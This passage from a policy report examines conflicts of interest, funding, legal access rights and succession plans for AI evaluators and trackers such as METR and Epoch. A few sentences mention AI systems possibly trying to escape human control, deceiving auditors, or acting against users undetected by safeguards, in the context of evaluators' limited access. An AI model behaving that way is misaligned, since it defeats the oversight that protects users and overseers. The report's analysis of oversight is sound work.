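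METR has not claimed to be an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, published after its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it wrote that it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight or accountability. Gyges criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for comparing embedded evaluators such as METR to bank supervisors, and METR for not correcting him. The criticism of the comparison is fair, since METR has no legal powers over Anthropic.

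The claims about indirect funding are harder to settle. Gyges says METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research institute RAND. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof. METR's public donor list includes neither Coefficient nor RAND, but the list is incomplete, so this doesn't refute the claim. Still, $10 million is more than METR spent in 2024, and if Gyges is right, METR has thanked individual donors by name while leaving out one of its largest sources of money. METR could settle the matter by publishing donation amounts, as Epoch does.

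There is better evidence that some donors have invested in Anthropic. The investors the company named when it announced its first large funding round, in May 2021, included Jaan Tallinn, who led the round; Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna founded Good Ventures, which provides most of the money that Coefficient gives away.

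Tallinn and Schmidt also have more direct ties to METR than the one through RAND. METR lists funding from Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and from grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money. METR bans donations from employees of leading AI companies, but the rule as stated doesn't cover shareholders who work elsewhere, so an early investor in Anthropic could still give METR millions of dollars.

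Gyges and Bak-Coleman concentrate on evaluators, but Epoch has even closer ties to these investors. Coefficient is its main donor, and Tallinn has also given money. Another donor, Leopold Aschenbrenner, runs an investment fund that specialises in AI. Epoch regularly compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies, so it could in principle favour Anthropic. But in its review of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Epoch cast doubt on the model's practical value for finding software flaws, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to please Anthropic's investors.

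Coefficient has rules for conflicts of interest among its staff. According to a summary it published under its old name, Open Philanthropy, its lawyers review what staff disclose at the start of a grant investigation. They may then tell those who approve the grant about a conflict, require an independent reviewer or have the staff member withdraw. This process can deal with a grant officer's friendships but can do little about the investments of the donors funding the grant.

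Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some of these billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That would remove their chance of personal profit, but a charity that holds AI shares has more to give when the shares rise, so its grantees would still have a distant interest in the companies' success.

It is also hard to predict which results such donors would want. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund work on AI risk because they worry about it, so they might welcome alarming findings, but as investors they might prefer reassuring ones. If critics treat both kinds of finding as signs of influence, no result could count against the charge, so critics would need to say in advance which way they expect a tracker's numbers to be biased.

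Epoch's semiconductor and AI shares also create a conflict of interest. It would gain if its publications persuaded investors that AI was growing quickly. Epoch doesn't disclose how much it holds, but the possible gain from influencing prices is probably small. If it had $10 million invested, a quarter of it in AI companies, a 10% rise in their shares would earn it $250,000, or 5% of its spending in 2025. A single Epoch chart is very unlikely to raise share prices across the industry by that much.

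Developers have more formal roles at the AI Index, with Google and OpenAI among its partners in 2024 and Anthropic's Jack Clark on its steering committee. Most of the Index's numbers come from other organisations, so its partners would have more scope to influence its choice of subjects and top takeaways than the numbers themselves. The 2026 edition gives little sign of such influence, since it highlights how little these three companies now disclose. But outsiders don't know what the committee discussed or left out.

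### Rules on conflicts, and their gaps

METR has a written conflict-of-interest policy, in which it promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. According to the passage that Bak-Coleman quotes, METR records the full details of any potential conflicts and how the people concerned contributed to the work. METR's own staff then have to judge whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

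The AI Evaluator Forum published a shared standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, where Transluce describes itself as the Forum's founder and chair. METR contributed to the standard. Under AEF-1, a developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators can publish a completed checklist with their results, as METR did with the Frontier Risk Report.

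*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes several gaps in the 19-page document. One item on the checklist is whether any staff on the evaluation *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. PNAS, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

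Researchers have evaluated companies that they had worked for or were discussing jobs with, and disclosure checklists don't always show these ties. One member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still no. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but his earlier job isn't listed in that report's checklist. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion by AI before co-writing a Transluce study that evaluated the company's GPT-4o.

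Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any of the three changed a result. In the first case, METR itself disclosed the job talks, which was more than the checklist required. Disclosure lets readers discount an assessment, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A person who hopes to join a company within weeks has a stronger reason to please it than someone who once worked there, and it would be reasonable to keep that person off the team.

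Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't expressly bar control by its rivals, who may benefit from a harsh verdict. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the work to continue. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations use a compromise on the panels that write their treatment guidelines: a member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

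Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators' donors don't have to disclose their stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. Donors' stakes would be fairly easy to add to the checklist, but the hope of future access is harder to address because honest evaluators want access too. In its September letter, AI Evaluator Forum went further than AEF-1 and called for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering result. Such funding can protect an evaluator's staff from losing their jobs, but the developer could still refuse to give them access again.

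Disclosing the last few years' employment and consulting would be a small burden. A ban on recent developer employees would be a much larger one, because most of the people who understand how developers train their newest models learned it at a developer.

Governments may eventually write their own rules. The European Commission's AI Office presents the results of a workshop on the subject in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office has its own ties to the field, since it buys technical advice from METR and Epoch.

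### Results that outsiders can check

An evaluator's ties matter less when readers can check its work. For example, outsiders could recompute METR's time horizons, so they know that counting failed human attempts would have made the horizons longer. METR did not use that method, though it was defensible and might have pleased donors who worry about rapid progress.

Outsiders can't check METR's judgement of the risks inside Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks evaluators should publish their evidence for this reason. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an evaluator could simply confirm or reject. An evaluator's verdict therefore involves a lot of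 judgement, and Cotra doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from judgements that others can't examine.

Cotra came to METR from Open Philanthropy, the kind of move Gyges objects to, but readers can assess this argument without trusting Cotra. When a developer has removed the evidence for a finding, readers can't assess the finding for themselves, and the more the developer redacts, the more they have to rely on the evaluator's independence.

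## Could law, pooled money or handover plans keep a series going?

An evaluator could criticise a company more freely if the company couldn't end its access and no single donor could end its funding. Lawmakers, developers and evaluators have proposed several ways to achieve this, and some are already in force. Most are meant for safety checks on particular models rather than measurements that continue for years, so they often help a series only indirectly.

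### What the European Union can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents. It can demand information from a developer (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), as 高 (2026) sets out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission can evaluate a model before release and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

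Developers must keep technical documentation that includes a model's parameter count and training compute, which Epoch would find very useful. The Commission's AI Office can ask to see this documentation, but the Commission must protect trade secrets. The public gets only a summary of the training data, which can give the data's size in broad ranges.

Independent trackers, like anyone else, can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach. This might prompt an investigation but wouldn't entitle them to see the results. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. If it appointed METR, METR could get access to an unreleased model even if the developer objected, but it would be working for the Commission and could not simply add the result to its public chart. The Commission can use Article 92 only to check compliance when documents aren't enough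 or to investigate serious risks, so it suits occasional investigations better than testing every new model.

So far, the only known uses of these powers are requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August and notes that developers of the riskiest models got extra questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and says more than 30 companies received requests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Without enough staff to test models, the AI Office could make little use of its right to do so.

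The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. But the developer chooses the evaluator, so it could replace METR with another qualified organisation and still follow the Code.

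Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They propose a common way of classifying access, because evaluators often get limited use of a model, little information and little time. A tracker could use such a classification to record the conditions behind each data point. Readers could then tell whether a model scored badly because it was weak or because the evaluator had too little time with it.

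The AI Office plans to discuss some of these details at a workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* covers whether embedded evaluators should have continuous, fixed-term or periodic access, and on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report. Duration matters most for a series, because a team that leaves after six weeks can produce only one data point. The workshop will gather expert opinion, so binding rules probably won't follow soon.

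The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers vetted by a national regulator the right to obtain internal data from very large online platforms to study certain risks. A similar right for AI would help trackers more than anything in the AI Act, but regulators would have to vet applicants and settle disputes over confidential information. This takes time. Researchers could not use the platform rules until October 2025, about three years after the law came into force.

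### American and British law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, report on its risks and on how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to give evaluators access or disclose the model's parameter count or training compute.

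Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use internally, but these aren't made public. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly report on serious safety incidents, based on compulsory reports from developers. This could become a useful series because it would include some incidents missed by journalists, whose coverage the OECD's incident monitor relies on.

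New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. Trackers can read what developers publish under either law, but neither law gives trackers a right to test anything.

California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Whether this would help keep a series going depends on the kind of audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. Continuous verification could produce results that are comparable over time,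 while a one-off audit might produce only a verdict. Mandatory audits would also increase demand for the few people who can do this work, some of whom now maintain public series.

An earlier federal attempt to make developers report failed. In October 2024, METR commented on a Commerce Department proposal to collect information regularly from companies training very large models. The proposal relied on an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never adopted the proposal. A later president could not have ended a reporting requirement set by Congress so easily.

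Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create such duties and a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost a developer about $91 million. The board would be a regulator, and trackers would benefit mainly if it published what it learned. Obernolte's bill would also help by protecting CAISI's existence, but a government centre can keep testing models without publishing the results, as CAISI has already done.

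Britain has no law that requires developers to let the AI Security Institute test their models. A parliamentary committee wants ministers to protect the institute's voluntary cooperation with developers. A legal right of access would be stronger, but only the institute would hold it, so British nonprofits would have no more access than they do now.

### What a company's promise is worth

Developers can promise access much faster than a parliament can require it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), under the accord companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether it works,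 and report to an independent board committee.

The accord could create steady work for evaluators, but it has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly. A company that withdrew would risk annoying the president and getting bad press, but it would pay no fine. Because the evaluator's report goes to the board committee, a company could follow all four steps without telling the public anything.

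OpenAI's conduct suggests that a company can replace a strong promise with a weaker one. Altman pledged employee-level access on 12 September, 17 days before the accord. When OpenAI announced its pilot in November, it presented the pilot as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz found it plausible that the pilot fulfilled the accord, but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the pledge.

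Access may have shrunk again since then. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo Research's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models could act against users, or whether safeguards would catch them doing so. Outsiders learned about the problem within weeks because Apollo had the right to explain such limits publicly, but this didn't restore the access.

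The September letter from the AI Evaluator Forum sets a higher standard. Its signatories want developers to use several evaluation organisations, let them speak directly to the board, and give them the same access as senior staff who do comparable work. Developers could redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security. The time limit would help a public series on internal models. Transluce currently cannot publish results on models that OpenAI has not released, but those results would eventually appear and a tracker could add them to its series.

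No developer has to follow the letter. Its signatories want these conditions standardised and enforced, and Anthropic's chief executive has proposed putting a related idea, embedded evaluators, into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI.

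Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is voluntary, but Amodei describes why breaking it might hurt the company. He says many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that ended outside evaluation could lose recruits. But this depends on candidates having a better alternative, so the loss would be much smaller if all the leading developers ended it together.

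Even a law based on Amodei's principles might not keep a particular series going. If it required companies to admit an embedded evaluator but let them choose which one, Anthropic could replace METR with Accenture and still comply. METR's measurements of Anthropic's internal models would then stop.

### Who else could pay?

METR's finances look much stronger than its 2024 tax filing suggested. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR had told supporters that its main work could use $15 million. If it spent that much in 2026 and then raised spending by half each year, the commitments would cover about three years, or nearly five if spending stayed at $15 million a year.

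METR's success doesn't help trackers that donors find less appealing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that leading AI companies would pay into and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. No evaluator would depend on a fee from the company it was judging. But the money would still come from the companies, which could stop paying if contributions were voluntary. Companies that never paid would also benefit from other people's trust in the evaluations.

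AI companies and charitable donors have already pooled money on a small scale. In 2023 they set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million for research. The Meridian Institute, which ran it, later closed, and the Frontier Model Forum took over direct management in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. The fund survived, but an organisation governed by AI companies gained more control over its grants. A pooled fund needs a plan for who takes over if its manager closes, as much as a tracker does.

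A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withdrawing. Bak-Coleman notes that embedded evaluation resembles the American system of resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has a legal right to inspect the plants and gets most of its budget from fees on the industry. A 0.05% levy on AI developers' revenue would raise $5 million for every $10 billion they earned, as much as Epoch spent in 2025.

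The difficulties are political and legal. A government would collect the money and decide who received it, and developers would have reason to dispute how their share was calculated. The EU charges large online platforms a fee for their supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide profit. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions charging them because the Commission had set the formula through the wrong kind of legal act. A fee based on profit would also collect nothing from an AI company that was losing money, however large the company.

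An endowment would free a tracker from both donors and governments. If the tracker costs C in its first year, its costs grow at rate g and its investments earn r, the endowment it needs is

E = C / (r − g)

Epoch would need a $125 million endowment, more than five times its largest grant, to continue at its 2025 size if its investments returned 7% a year and its costs grew by 3% a year. If its costs grew by 15% a year, no endowment would be enough, because costs would outgrow the investments. A reasonable objection to an endowment is that donors may get more from $125 million by spending it now if the next few years of AI matter most.

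Long public contracts have kept some other series going for decades. Since the 1970s, the US National Science Foundation has supported the General Social Survey, a regular survey of Americans' attitudes run by researchers at the University of Chicago. Paying for all of Epoch's 2025 work would take about 6% of the British institute's annual budget. But a government can fail to renew a contract, and American agencies can usually cancel one early if it suits them. The government might also ask for changes to what the tracker measures or when it publishes, so the contract would need to guarantee publication.

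A tracker could also cap the share of its income from any one donor, much as METR once capped donations from AI company employees. If other donors give D and the cap is a fraction s, the largest donor can give at most D × s / (1 − s). Epoch's other listed donations for 2026 come to $646,000. With a cap of one half, it could have accepted only the same amount from Coefficient, for a total of about $1.3 million, roughly a quarter of what it spent in 2025. With a cap of 80%, the total would have been $3.2 million. Because a cap would have reduced Epoch's income now to guard against a possible loss later, it would do better to accept the money and put part of it into a reserve.

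### Making the work easier to take over

Money and access are of little use to a successor that can't repeat the measurements, and open code makes repeating them easier. Between March and June 2026, METR released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, for others, including at least one government unit, to use. Releasing software takes relatively little extra work if METR maintains it anyway, and outside users can find faults and learn how it works. A successor would still need METR's tasks, some of which are private.

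METR could leave a sealed copy of its private tasks with another organisation, together with the scoring code, the records of how long people took and instructions for opening the deposit. Academic publishers have a similar arrangement in CLOCKSS, which stores journals and makes one freely available if nobody publishes it any more. Unlike CLOCKSS, the organisation taking over METR's tasks would have to use them without publishing them. Each extra copy would also make a leak more likely, and the deposit would go out of date quickly unless METR added its newer, harder tasks.

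A public body could host such a deposit. NIST has tested companies' face recognition software for years on images that it keeps private. Companies submit their software voluntarily, partly because customers look at the results. AI developers are less likely to hand over their models, but the example shows that a government laboratory can keep test material secret and still publish a regular series of results.

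Retired models are a different problem because only the developer has a copy. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. This makes later tests possible but doesn't oblige Anthropic to let anyone run them. A developer could reopen a few old models to trackers for a week or two when a method changes, rather than keep every one available all year. It could also give several months' notice before retiring any model. The notice would cost almost nothing, and METR has already shown its value by testing two OpenAI models just before they became unavailable.

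Having two organisations measure the same thing protects a series better than any archive, because the second already has the staff and equipment. The British and American institutes test some models together. According to the AI Security Institute, an international network of government institutes has also agreed on principles for reporting evaluations in enough detail for others to replicate them, including using standard templates. These arrangements make it easier for one organisation to check or continue another's work, although some of the work is done twice.

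The two series need to overlap for a while so that readers can convert one into the other. METR's January revisions changed its results for three models of similar strength by 18%, 29% and 55%. If the ratio between two organisations' results varied that much from model to model, an overlap of three models would leave a 95% margin of error of about 40% on the average conversion, or nearly two months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. With ten models, the margin would be about 10%, or two weeks. METR has been adding about one model a month, so ten would take most of a year.

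That calculation assumes the ratio doesn't depend on how strong the model is, which wasn't true of METR's older results. A successor should therefore start well before the first tracker stops, while the models it needs for comparison are still available.

Naming a successor in advance would cost little. American charities that dissolve must pass on their remaining assets for charitable purposes, so Epoch or METR could specify which organisation should get the data, the private tasks and any reserve. But the successor might change its mind before then, or continue only part of the work, as Hugging Face did with Papers with Code. A written agreement should state which measurements the successor will continue and for how long, and provide some money for them.

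### If Epoch lost Coefficient

If Coefficient made no more grants to Epoch, Epoch would have to decide which work to keep. Its series on training compute would be a strong candidate because so many others rely on it. If five people could maintain the series for the leading models, the first year would cost about $1.2 million at Epoch's average cost per employee. Three years would cost about $4.2 million if costs rose by 15% a year.

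Epoch could pay for this by putting 18% of its October 2026 grant in a reserve for that series alone. It might need less, since other donors' gifts in 2026 would cover about half of the first year. Coefficient could help by agreeing to give a year's notice before ending its support, which would have no downside for Coefficient as long as it meant to continue.

Three years should be long enough to find another donor or hand over the work. Stanford would be a natural successor because the AI Index already depends on the data, but it would have to hire people to make the estimates. Epoch's staff could work alongside them on the same new models for several months, compare results and record why any differ. Five people could not keep all of Epoch's other work going, so the data centre tracker and many smaller models would probably get less attention.

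### If METR lost all pre-release access

If every developer stopped giving METR early access, it could still test models for its public time-horizon series after their release, but it might have to pay for the runs. Testing 12 models a year, with roughly a thousand runs each, would cost between $600,000 and $6 million if an average run cost between $50 and $500. METR's recent funding could cover even $6 million a year for several years, but that would leave less for building new tasks.

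METR would still need some cooperation, because it uses its private tasks only with hosts that agree not to keep data from the runs. Developers sell many of their models through cloud companies as well as directly, so METR might get suitable terms from another host. If it couldn't, it would have to rely on public tasks, which developers can train on. A law could solve this with little burden on companies by requiring them to offer qualified testers the same no-retention terms they offer large business customers.

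Money could not replace METR's view of internal models, but a small disclosure requirement could make up for part of its loss. If developers had to state when they first used each model internally, outsiders could calculate the lag between internal use and public release, and correct the trend for changes in that lag. They would learn this only once a model came out, and would learn nothing about models that were never released. California lawmakers could add these dates to what large developers must already publish.
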